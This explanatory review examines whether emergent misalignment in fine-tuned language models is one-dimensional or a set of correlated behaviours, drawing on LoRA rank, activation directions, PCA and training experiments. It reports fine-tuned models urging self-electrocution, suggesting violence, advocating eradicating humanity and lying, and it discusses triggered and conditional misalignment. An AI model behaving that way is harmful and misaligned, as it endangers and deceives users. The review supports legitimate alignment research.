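# Is narrow misalignment in language models one-dimensional or a structured set of correlated behaviours?

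## Emergent misalignment and the competing descriptions of it

Developers first train a large language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then train it to act as a helpful assistant. Companies and researchers who use the model often train it further on a small dataset of their own. Researchers call this fine-tuning, and "a fine-tune" is the model that results from one starting model and one dataset.

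Fine-tuning a language model on narrow data, such as bad medical advice, often changes its behaviour more broadly than people expect. Emergent misalignment is misaligned behaviour that appears outside the training domain after this kind of fine-tuning. If the misaligned behaviour stays within the training domain, it is called narrow misalignment. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment many times but still disagree about how to describe it. It may be a single quantity, a general badness that rises everywhere at once, or a set of related behaviours that rise by different amounts for partly different reasons.

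Most experiments on the question use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. LoRA freezes the model's weights, the large matrices of numbers it computes with, and trains only a small adapter. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) specify this freezing for their own runs in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) write the resulting change to a weight matrix as ΔW = (α/r)·BA, where B and A are two thin matrices, α is a scaling constant, and r is the rank, which limits how many independent patterns the change can contain. A square weight matrix of width 5,120 has about 26 million entries, while an adapter of rank 32 for the same matrix has about 330,000.

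### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025, and a version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. The details here are second-hand, from later papers that reuse their data and methods. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant replies with insecure code. When they then asked the model about other things, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

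*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a control that Betley and colleagues ran to test whether bad code simply damages a model. They fine-tuned on the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code barely differed between the two datasets, so the code alone cannot be the cause. The datasets differed in the apparent intent of whoever was supplying the code.

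The control may not hold for every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, with 400 answers per fine-tune. The insecure-code fine-tunes gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational ones 4.5% to 8.0%, so the order was, if anything, reversed. These rates are low, and a more sensitive measurement at the first training step did separate the two datasets in the expected direction. Still, the behavioural result is best treated as a finding about GPT-4o until someone shows it on smaller models.

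Training on narrow data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the insecure-code effect and then tested incorrect answers written for eight other domains, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every incorrect dataset made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, more so than the code did, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. OpenAI's companion article, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that when asked for ten quick ways to make money, the original model began with freelancing, while the version trained on bad car advice began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Many later studies use three datasets that Turner and colleagues released in 2025, which contain bad medical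 advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports.

### The usual score, and what it leaves out

Most papers measure emergent misalignment as Betley and colleagues did. The fine-tuned model answers each of a set of open-ended questions many times. A second language model, the judge, rates every answer separately for alignment and coherence, each from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is at least 50, and the model's misalignment score is the percentage of answers that count as misaligned.

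The coherence rule keeps garbled text from being mistaken for malice, since fine-tuning can also make a model worse at writing sensible answers. The rule does not require answers to be true. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reprints the judge's instructions, which allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100 for coherence.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. By Nadaf's account, Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. Haseeb and Tahir require a coherence score of 70. Wang and colleagues use a stricter rubric, under which stating a desire for more power does not by itself count as misalignment; the model has to show malicious intent or promote something illegal or unethical. Nadaf's judge gave only about ten distinct alignment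 scores, so a cut-off at 30 mostly measured how often it gave one particular score.

Better judges and agreed thresholds would fix much of this, but the score would still be one number. For example, two hypothetical fine-tunes, A and B, might each give 400 answers.

| Misaligned answers, by kind | Fine-tune A | Fine-tune B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | 70 | 5 |
| Lies to the user | 5 | 40 |
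| Hostility to humans | 5 | 35 |
| Total | 80 | 80 |
| Usual score | 20% | 20% |

A and B are equally misaligned by the usual score. But A is reckless and B is deceitful and hostile, so a safeguard built against one could easily miss the other. A third fine-tune, C, with 14, 1 and 1 answers in the same rows, would score 4% and show the same pattern as A at a fifth of the strength. One number per model would be enough if all real fine-tunes differed as A and C do, but not if they differ as A and B do.

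A behaviour profile is the list of changes in separately measured misaligned behaviours after fine-tuning. Severity is the overall size of that profile, whatever its shape. Cases A and B have the same severity but different shapes, while A and C have the same shape but different severities. Domingues and colleagues built the EMERGE benchmark to measure these profiles. It scores eight behaviours, each against its own rubric, and compares each fine-tuned model with the model it started from. It also excludes questions from the training domain and tracks general ability, so that a model that has only become less competent is not mistaken for a malicious one.

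### Four hypotheses

Much of the argument concerns a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it reads and writes. An activation direction is a vector that changes the model's behaviour when added to the activations or removed from them. Researchers call adding a multiple of this vector "steering" and removing the activations' component along it "ablation".

**One dominant direction.** The best-known form of this view comes from Soligo and colleagues (2025), whose claims are described here only as other papers report them. For each of several models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets, they computed the average difference between the model's activations on misaligned and on aligned answers. Li and colleagues report that the resulting directions were very similar, and Haseeb and Tahir report that a direction from one fine-tuned model could suppress misalignment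 in another. Nghiem and colleagues call their own version "rank-1-dominant". When they tracked seven traits inside models during fine-tuning, a single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation, leaving about a fifth not explained by that axis.

Wang and colleagues suggest why this might happen. A model learns to represent many sorts of character from its original training text, including nasty ones. Bad answers about cars are more likely to come from a nasty character than from a helpful assistant, so strengthening that character helps the model fit fine-tuning data made up of such answers. This also strengthens the character's other habits, including those that have nothing to do with cars. In GPT-4o, they found an internal "toxic persona" feature that controlled emergent misalignment more strongly than any other feature they tested.

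Another view is that emergent misalignment has **several independent mechanisms**. The same paper gives this view some support, because Wang and colleagues also found that different datasets produced different kinds of misbehaviour and activated different mixtures of features. The papers closest to this view don't claim that the mechanisms are fully independent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes two processes, which can happen at once. Fine-tuning may push the assistant towards a darker character, which need not damage the model's repertoire of characters. It may also degrade the repertoire itself, so that the characters become poorer and harder to tell apart.

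Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six harmful domains. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems. The second group is some evidence against a one-dimensional account, under which behaviour and self-description should change together, though a model's reports about itself may be unreliable.

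**A general factor plus trait-specific parts.** This description borrows from intelligence testing, where people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists infer from those correlations a single hidden variable, the general factor or *g*. If misalignment had the same structure, each behaviour would change by a shared amount multiplied by its own sensitivity, plus a remainder specific to that behaviour. Petrova and Burden (2026) draw the analogy with *g* explicitly in *Pressure Reveals Character*. They tested 24 released models from nine companies on 904 scenarios and found that models which did well on one kind of aligned behaviour tended to do well on the rest. Self-preservation was the exception, since models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on general alignment. These results describe how finished products differ from one another, and they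 don't show whether harmful fine-tuning shifts a single model's behaviours together in the same pattern.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) address that question more directly. They pushed models towards one trait at a time, by fine-tuning and by other methods, and measured how the other traits changed. Three factors, rather than one, accounted for about half of the variance. They also found that some changes, which they call drift, appeared across many runs whichever trait they had targeted. A general factor inferred from fine-tuned models could therefore partly reflect the effects of fine-tuning itself rather than anything specific to harmful data.

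Li and colleagues reject the search for a universal misalignment direction and instead examine how misalignment depends on similarity to the training data. They collected 822 real user questions that a malicious model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning each model, they measured how far each question's activations lay from the average activations of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, they scored the model's answers. Questions closer to the training data tended to get worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The same models showed almost no correlation before fine-tuning (−0.07).

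That correlation is probably weaker for single questions than the reported figures suggest, because the authors averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer for each model. It did hold across many layers, however. Question type is also a confound for the three advice datasets, where open-ended questions tended to lie closer to the training data and also leave more room for a harmful answer. This confound did not appear for insecure code.

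*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) suggests why similarity between inputs would matter. If a layer turns an input h into hW, and training changes W by ΔW, then the output changes by hΔW, so similar inputs receive similar changes. The paper's experiments concern a related effect, which it distinguishes from emergent misalignment. Models trained on acceptable answers, for instance about selecting farm animals by sex, gave discriminatory answers to similarly structured questions about people. Other kinds of question were mostly unaffected. For emergent misalignment itself, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the damage as broad but uneven across questions, and reports that fine-tuning shifts the activations of training and test prompts in similar directions.

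These hypotheses are not fully mutually exclusive. The similarity hypothesis concerns which questions get misaligned answers, while the other three concern what changes and how the changes are related. Misalignment could therefore vary along a single dimension and still be stronger on questions that resemble the training data. A general factor with very small trait-specific parts would also be hard to distinguish from one dominant direction. Domingues and colleagues note that the competing explanations of emergent misalignment each rest on a different combination of models, data and training set-ups, so the existing results cannot be compared directly to decide between them.

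### Ease of learning and number of dimensions

Two claims often appear together in this debate: that general misalignment is easier for a model to learn than narrow misalignment, and that general misalignment has one dimension. Zhang and colleagues attribute the first claim to a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues, and say it rests on measures of efficiency and stability. People tend to read the 2025 work on similar directions as making the second claim. Together, the claims offer an appealing explanation for why narrow misalignment is hard to isolate: training finds a single existing direction that makes the model behave worse in every domain, and using that direction is easier than learning to behave badly only in medicine.

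Either claim could be true without the other. The claim about ease compares two possible results of training on the same data, a model that is misaligned only in medicine and one that is misaligned everywhere. The claim about dimensions concerns whether models that are misaligned everywhere differ in anything besides severity. Suppose that training on bad medical advice always made models reckless in every domain, that training on insecure code always made them deceitful in every domain, and that both results were easier to reach than their narrow versions. General misalignment would then always be the easier outcome, but it would have at least two dimensions. Or suppose that broadly misaligned models differed only in severity, but that training could produce a medicine-only version just as easily. General misalignment would then have one dimension but be no easier to reach than the narrow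 kind.

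## What "rank one" means for weights, activations and behaviour

A table of numbers is rank-one if every row is a multiple of the same pattern. Research on emergent misalignment applies this idea to the changes that fine-tuning makes in a model's weights, activations and measured behaviour. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

### Weights

A rank-one LoRA adapter consists of two vectors, a and b. If the original layer turns an input x into Wx, the adapted layer produces

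Wx + b(a·x)

The dot product a·x is a single number, so the adapter can only move the layer's output along the line set by b, by an amount that depends on the input. Here b includes the scaling constant α. If a·x is 2 for one prompt, 0 for another and −1 for a third, the outputs move by 2b, 0 and −b. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) calls a the condition direction and b the steering direction, although its adapters set negative values of a·x to zero and so never move the output along −b.

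So a rank-one update need not affect every input, and in principle it could even produce narrow misalignment. If a·x were large for medical questions and close to zero for everything else, the model would change only when someone asked about medicine. Low rank alone therefore can't explain why misalignment spreads.

Rank is also counted separately for each matrix. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes a model with rank-one adapters on seven matrices in every layer, giving hundreds of pairs of a and b. Such "rank-one fine-tuning" can change a model in many ways at once.

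A much stricter test uses only one pair of vectors. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) followed an earlier set-up by Turner and colleagues and trained a single rank-one adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. The model became broadly misaligned, so one pair of vectors is enough to cause emergent misalignment in that model. A larger adapter might cause it in a different way, and other datasets might lead to a different b.

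### Activations

Suppose fine-tuning shifts a layer's activations on prompt x by a vector δ(x). The mean shift is the average of δ(x) over many prompts. It is always a single vector, however much the individual shifts vary, so finding one for a particular fine-tune is not evidence that its misalignment is one-dimensional.

This can be made into a falsifiable claim in two ways. The first claim is that one model's shifts on different prompts all lie along nearly the same line, and the second is that the mean shifts of models fine-tuned on different datasets do. The hypothesis of one dominant direction depends mostly on the second claim.

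Researchers usually compare directions by their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

which ignores the lengths of the vectors. It equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite ways.

Unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are almost always close to perpendicular. Suppose two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, with the axes rotated so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical coordinate is about 1/√d in size. In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a typical cosine is therefore about 1/64, or 0.016, in size. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026)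 derives the full distribution of the cosine and uses three standard deviations as its threshold for significance, which would be about 0.047 here.

A cosine of 0.2 is nearly 13 standard deviations from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it. But the angle between the two vectors is still about 78 degrees, and the part of one that lies along the other accounts for only 4% of its squared length (0.2² = 0.04). Someone could fairly describe two such directions as significantly related or as mostly different. The claim that two datasets produce *the same* direction requires a cosine close to 1, which is a much stronger result than a cosine that chance can't explain.

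The 1/√d formula also assumes that vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, which isn't true of real activation shifts. Nadaf used a model 5,120 dimensions wide, for which the formula gives 0.014. But random adapters matched to the real ones scored 0.16 on an index of how well their activation shifts aligned, and 0.11 after a correction for a component common to all of them. This higher baseline matters little for the real misaligned models, which scored 0.90, but it could account for most of a cosine of 0.2.

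### Behaviour

For behaviour, the relevant table has one row per fine-tune and one column per trait. The entry D_ij is the change in trait j in fine-tune i, so each row is a behaviour profile. The one-dimensional claim is that

D_ij = s_i l_j + e_ij

with e_ij small. Here s_i is the severity of fine-tune i, l_j is the loading of trait j (how strongly that trait responds to severity), and e_ij is whatever the product fails to explain. Doubling every loading and halving every severity would leave the products unchanged, so only the ratios between loadings carry information.

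The loadings can differ. Dangerous advice could always rise three times as much as hostility, and misalignment would still have one dimension. But the equation doesn't allow that ratio to change from one fine-tune to the next. Three made-up profiles show the difference between fixed and changing ratios.

| Fine-tune | Dangerous advice | Deception | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
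| Q | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| R | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Loadings of 3, 2 and 1 fit P exactly with a severity of 0.30 and Q exactly with a severity of 0.15. No single severity fits R, which would need about 0.07 to match its score for dangerous advice, 0.35 for deception and 0.10 for hostility. The least-squares fit is 0.15, which equals Q's severity, so R's predicted profile is the same as Q's. That prediction is 0.25 too high for dangerous advice and 0.40 too low for deception.

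The hypotheses about emergent misalignment differ in how they explain those errors. If there is one dominant direction, R's extra deception should be noise and should vanish when someone retrains the model on the same data. If there is a general factor with trait-specific parts, some of the extra deception should reappear. If there are several independent mechanisms, no single set of loadings would fit most fine-tunes well. Under the similarity hypothesis, R might look deceptive only because the deception questions resembled its training data, so a different set of deception questions could give a different profile.

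### Eigenvalues and the participation ratio

Real profiles never fit one pattern exactly, but we can measure how much of the variation one pattern captures. The standard tool is principal component analysis. It starts from the covariance matrix, which shows how much each trait varies across fine-tunes and how each pair of traits varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are patterns of traits, and the strengths of different patterns are uncorrelated across the fine-tunes. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its pattern, and the pattern with the largest eigenvalue gives the first principal component.

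Every dataset has a first principal component, even if the traits are unrelated, so finding one doesn't show that the traits are correlated. The share of the variance it explains is more useful. If the traits were unrelated and had equal variance, that share would be a third for three traits and an eighth for eight, or somewhat more in a small sample.

The participation ratio summarises all the eigenvalues λ in one number:

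(Σλ)² / Σλ²

If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is n. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) points out that shrinking one of the n gives a value between n − 1 and n, which makes the ratio a softer version of rank. For eigenvalues of 3, 0.5 and 0.5, the sum is 4 and the sum of squares is 9.5, so the ratio is 16/9.5, or about 1.68. The first component accounts for 75% of the variance.

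Different sets of eigenvalues can give the same ratio, so a ratio of 1.68 doesn't tell us the number of mechanisms, or even that there are fewer than two. Two eigenvalues of about 2.87 and 1.13 also give 1.68, but with a single second pattern that has 28% of the variance, whereas the original example has two weaker patterns with 12.5% each. The eigenvalues themselves are therefore worth checking when a paper reports them. Domingues and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.63 for their eight behaviours, where 1 would mean that all eight move together and 8 that they vary independently.

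The result also depends on whether the data are first centred by subtracting the average profile, as principal component analysis normally does. With centring, the first component of P, Q and R accounts for 76% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 1.57. Without it, the best single pattern accounts for 91% of the total squared size of the profiles, because all three contain only positive numbers and so have much in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes about its own use of the ratio that centred data show the shape of the spread and not the shared mean direction. The 91% is relevant to whether harmful fine-tuning has a typical effect, and the 76% to whether fine-tunes differ from that effect in only one way.

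Domingues and colleagues go further and subtract a separate average for each training dataset. This isolates how the behaviours vary together across models trained on the same data, but it also removes any average difference between, say, models trained on insecure code and models trained on bad medical advice. The participation ratio can therefore be low after this step even if the datasets produce quite different profiles.

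The scale of each trait also affects the measured dimensionality. If three traits are unrelated, but one has a variance of 100 and the others have a variance of 1, the participation ratio of their covariance matrix is 1.04, which looks almost one-dimensional. Using correlations instead gives every trait the same variance and a ratio of 3. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, standardises its 15 outcomes for this reason. The drawback is that a trait that barely changes, and whose few changes are mostly measurement noise, counts as much as any other.

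Finally, a small sample limits how many dimensions a study can find. Two profiles always lie on a line once their average is subtracted, and three always lie in a plane. A study of three fine-tunes therefore can't find more than two dimensions, even if more exist.

### Why one level does not imply another

A high-rank change in the weights can shift activations along what is effectively a single direction. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained rank-64 adapters on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B, for tasks such as choosing risky options or working out the identity of an unnamed city. They recorded the vectors that each adapter added at 40 positions in two texts, one from the training data and the other an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosines between these vectors were nearly always close to 1 in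 absolute value, so each adapter in effect used only one of the 64 directions available to it. None of these tasks tested for emergent misalignment, but the results show that an adapter's permitted rank is a poor guide to how many directions it uses.

Conversely, adding the same vector can have different effects on different prompts. In another experiment, Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a single vector to make the model choose risky options if a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. They added the vector to the last token whether or not the trigger was present, and the model still behaved correctly on almost all new examples of the training task. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the model attends to, so that the trigger affects the model's choice when present. In support of this, the behaviour disappeared when they restored the original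 attention queries at the last token in all layers.

Behaviour profiles with different shapes are not proof of separate mechanisms, because the layers after a push are nonlinear. As a toy example, suppose the score for dangerous advice equals the size of the push, while the score for deception stays at zero until the push exceeds 1 and then equals the excess. Pushes of 0.5, 1 and 2 then give profiles of (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The ratio between the two traits changes, and a principal component analysis would find a second dimension, even though there is only one internal cause.

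A model's position along one activation axis also doesn't determine its behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues found two fine-tunes of LLaMA 3.1 8B that had moved almost equally far along the dominant axis, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The two models differed on the seven underlying trait measurements that the single axis had merged.

It is also hard to infer an internal direction from behaviour. If pushes along two perpendicular directions each raise every trait in the same proportions, the behaviour profiles will be rank-one even though there are two directions inside the model. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general argument that such ambiguity is unavoidable. For a small push v, the change in the model's output scores is approximately Jv, where the matrix J describes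 how sensitive those scores are to the activations. If another vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and no test of the output can distinguish them. The argument holds only approximately for larger pushes. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a v₀ that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

They also tested this on two models by extracting steering vectors for traits such as politeness and truthfulness in two ways. The cosines between the paired vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but the steered outputs differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations on every trait. I would not rely heavily on that result, because two vectors that both had little effect would also produce similar outputs.

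In a cleaner example, Wang, Engels and colleagues retrained a steering vector for the same task from different random starting points, and the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity with one another.

During training, too, findings about the weights don't always carry over to activations or behaviour. Rao and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour, with a matching turn in the direction of the adapter's vectors. Rao and colleagues saw an abrupt turn around step 200 when they first trained a model on risky advice, but none when they then trained the same model on safe advice and again on risky advice. They conclude that such turns don't consistently track misalignment. Nadaf found that removing a small set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, while removing the same directions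 from the weight updates had no effect. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so the comparison is not exact, but a direction can evidently matter in the activations without being necessary in the weight updates.

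## Training tests: can misalignment be confined to one domain?

A rank-one adapter could in principle make a model misaligned only when someone asks about medicine, but training might not find that solution. The best-known work on this question is a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues, described here only as later papers report it. According to Li and colleagues, it argues that emergent misalignment is easier to induce than task-specific misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) adds that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the model's parameters and is more stable. Soligo and colleagues could suppress the spread with a KL penalty, which penalises a model for departing from the original model's output probabilities, but misalignment generalised again after a little training without the penalty.

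Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) add in *Conditional misalignment* that Soligo and colleagues found distinct linear representations for broad and narrow misalignment, with the broad one as the default. If so, a one-dimensional account can describe only what training produces by default, because a second direction is available.

### Why an unconditional change is easier

The usual argument is that for a narrow solution, a model must learn both the bad behaviour and when to use it, while for a general solution it needs to learn only the behaviour. A toy version of the rank-one adapter from the previous section, b(a·x), illustrates this.

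Suppose every prompt has an activation vector c, and medical prompts have an extra component u at right angles to it. Let c have length 10 and u length 2. The adapter should produce a·x = 1 on medical prompts. Three choices of a all fit the medical data perfectly:

| Choice of a | Length of a | a·x, medical prompts | a·x, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| c/100 (general) | 0.100 | 1 | 1 |
| u/4 (narrow) | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |
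| (c + u)/104 (shortest) | 0.098 | 1 | 0.96 |

The narrow solution must be five times as long as the general one because it relies on the small part of the activation that is specific to medicine. Gradient descent that starts from a = 0 and uses only medical prompts reaches the third solution, which is almost completely general.

This calculation does not use the vector b, so the argument supports a preference for unconditional solutions whether or not different datasets lead to the same b.

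The preference also depends on the prompts. If u also had length 10, the narrow and general solutions would be equally long, and the shortest solution would give 0.5 on other prompts. Misalignment would then spread less to questions less like the training data, as Li and colleagues found.

Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, makes a similar argument about character in an interview with Qureshi (2026). An assistant that sabotages Python code but is kind and honest about everything else would have a very strange personality, and the original training text contains few like it. A generally bad character is a more probable explanation of the same data. Evans adds that this isn't a full explanation, since neural networks can learn very specific, almost memorised behaviours. He also says there are many ways to be misaligned, from Nazi sympathies to an amoral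 interest in making paperclips. The argument from character holds if any one of these is more probable than the narrowly bad assistant.

### Adding examples from other domains

In the toy example, training favours the narrow solution once the data include ordinary prompts on which a·x should be zero. Kaczér and colleagues tried something close to this with real models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful data from four domains and mixed in 5% harmless examples on general subjects. They chose examples whose answers were much less likely under misaligned models than under an aligned model, and dropped refusals. The misaligned models had been fine-tuned on data from the other domains.

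| Harmful data | Misaligned answers to general questions: harmful data only | With 5% added | Misaligned answers in the training domain: harmful data only | With 5% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.3% | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.5% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.3% | 16.8% | 18.2% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the drop in general misalignment is much too large and consistent to dismiss as variation between runs. On these tests, a small amount of extra data was enough to confine the misbehaviour, so "narrow misalignment is hard" is true only in the sense that harmful data alone don't produce it.

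Other methods preserved less of the narrow behaviour. With a KL penalty, the medical model gave misaligned answers to 1.6% of general questions but only 35.8% of medical ones. Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the harmful training examples, so it also penalised the behaviour they wanted to keep. Adding an "evil" activation vector during training, to reduce the training pressure to learn one, lowered the two rates to 0.2% and 29.7%. Nadaf removed a persona subspace during fine-tuning, which eliminated the narrow behaviour.

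Confined misbehaviour can also appear without such help. Bakman and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on acceptable answers about animal breeding, and its rate of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 1.6% to 29.2%. On the usual emergent misalignment questions, the rate was only 1.5%. Up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably remove a similar effect for privacy, while aligned examples from the affected domain did. This is a clear case of fine-tuning that changes behaviour in one area and leaves most others alone, although it isn't narrow misalignment in the strict sense, because the training answers were acceptable and the harm appeared in a neighbouring domain. One possible reason is that sensible advice about livestock is no evidence of a bad character, so training on it doesn't teach the model to behave badly in general.

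### Changing the learning schedule

Zhang and colleagues kept the data fixed and looked for solutions that were less broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The rate fell smoothly in some runs, fell and then jumped back up in some, and rose and fell in cycles in others. They also varied the initial warm-up period. Larger steps partway through training might have moved the model from one solution to another.

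They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a higher alignment score outside finance. A large alignment gap would suggest that the better run had generalised less from the financial training. On the usual set of 24 questions, the largest gap was 16 to 17 points out of 100. It shrank to about 4 points on 200 general user questions, and to about 2 points on 320 questions designed to test harmfulness.

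Even these small gaps probably overstate the real differences, because the largest gap among many noisy scores will be above zero even if all the runs are equally misaligned. Training loss and alignment score on the 320 questions had a correlation of 0.84, so lower loss went with worse alignment. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the runs reached either the same solution or different ones that were all broadly misaligned.

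The experiment is a weak test of how hard narrow misalignment is to learn. Every schedule minimised the same loss on the same financial examples, and that loss gave no advantage to a narrow solution. Similarly, changing the step size in the toy example would change how quickly training reached the shortest a, but not where it ended up. The result makes it less likely that broad misalignment is an accident of one training recipe, at least for this model and dataset. It doesn't show how many dimensions misalignment has, because a single dataset and a single alignment score can't reveal different kinds of misalignment.

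### Worlds with known domains and tasks

With real text, nobody knows exactly how similar medicine and finance are for a model. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, avoided this problem by building artificial worlds and training small GPT-2 models on them from scratch. In these worlds, a domain is a set of 16 hidden "steps" and the probabilities of moving from one to another. A prompt is a walk of three to six steps, each written as a short string of tokens. A task is a rule for choosing which steps to give as the answer.

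Every task had two valid answers, and the researchers arbitrarily called one "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They pretrained the model on both, fine-tuned it to give the aligned answer everywhere, and then trained it for ten steps on misaligned answers to one task in one domain. The first world had five domains and six tasks, for 30 combinations in total.

| Task | Aligned answer | Misaligned answer | Rise in misaligned answers across the five domains (percentage points) |
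|---|---|---|---|
| Unique or repeated (trained) | First step that occurs once | First step that occurs more than once | 84 to 93 |
| Most or least frequent | Most frequent step | Least frequent step | 59 to 78 |
| Last or first | Last step | First step | 28 to 39 |
| Two tasks based on position | Varies | Varies | 11 to 21 |
| Majority or minority | Step that fills over half the walk | First other step | About 0 |

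The misaligned behaviour spread beyond the training domain, rising just as much in a domain that had almost nothing in common with it (a similarity of about 0.01, where 1 means identical). The task mattered far more than the domain. The researchers report a similar result for eight of the twelve tasks in a second world, which had ten domains. Misaligned answers to the trained task rose by 37 points on average, and also rose in two domains that the model had never seen in earlier training. Misaligned answers rose by 41 and 34 points on two other tasks, and by 5 points or less on the remaining five.

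Askin and colleagues attribute the transfer between tasks to similar rules for selecting steps, but that can't be the whole explanation. One step rarely makes up more than half of such a short walk. When none does, the majority task uses the last step for the aligned answer and the first for the misaligned one, just as the last-or-first task does. Yet one of these tasks barely changed while the other rose by 28 to 39 points.

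These worlds contain no harmful content and no evil characters, so misaligned answers can spread between domains without a persona causing the spread. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether deception and hostility rise together in a language model.

The researchers also tested real text. They crossed medicine, finance and sports with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation) and fine-tuned a separate model on harmful answers from each of the 12 combinations. Again, misalignment spread easily from one subject to another but less easily from one task to another. For Llama 3.1 8B, models trained on harmful tutoring gave misaligned answers 69% of the time on average across all 12 combinations, compared with 23% for those trained on harmful summaries. Part of that gap may come from the data, because the researchers accepted milder examples of harmful summaries.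 Many earlier experiments changed the subject but kept the task, training models on advice and testing them with requests for advice about something else, so they may have made misalignment look more universal than it is.

Good behaviour also spread. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on aligned answers from almost any one of the 12 combinations brought its misalignment close to zero, whichever combination had caused it. Fine-tuning may therefore tend to produce unconditional changes in general, not only when it causes misalignment.

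Askin and colleagues also tested whether a single activation direction could explain the change in the artificial worlds. They compared the aligned and misaligned models' activations on the same prompts from the trained combination and took the direction that best captured the differences. In the first world, they shifted the aligned model's activations along this direction by five times the average shift that fine-tuning had caused. The share of aligned answers over all 30 combinations fell from 96% to 23%, and nearly all of the rest were misaligned. This spread the behaviour further than fine-tuning, which had produced 42% misaligned answers.

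Pushing the misaligned model the other way worked much less well. Misaligned answers fell from 42% to 32%, about a quarter of the way back to the aligned model's rate. In the second world, where the researchers tested only the trained task, the forward push raised misaligned answers from 22% to 44%. The reverse push lowered them from 58% to 49%, again about a quarter of the way back. One direction was therefore enough to cause much of the behaviour, but it did not account for everything fine-tuning changed. Askin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning settles the model into a lower-loss solution that one direction only partly undoes. Fine-tuning may also have shifted different prompts by different amounts, which subtracting the same vector from all of them can't reverse.

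### Misalignment behind a condition

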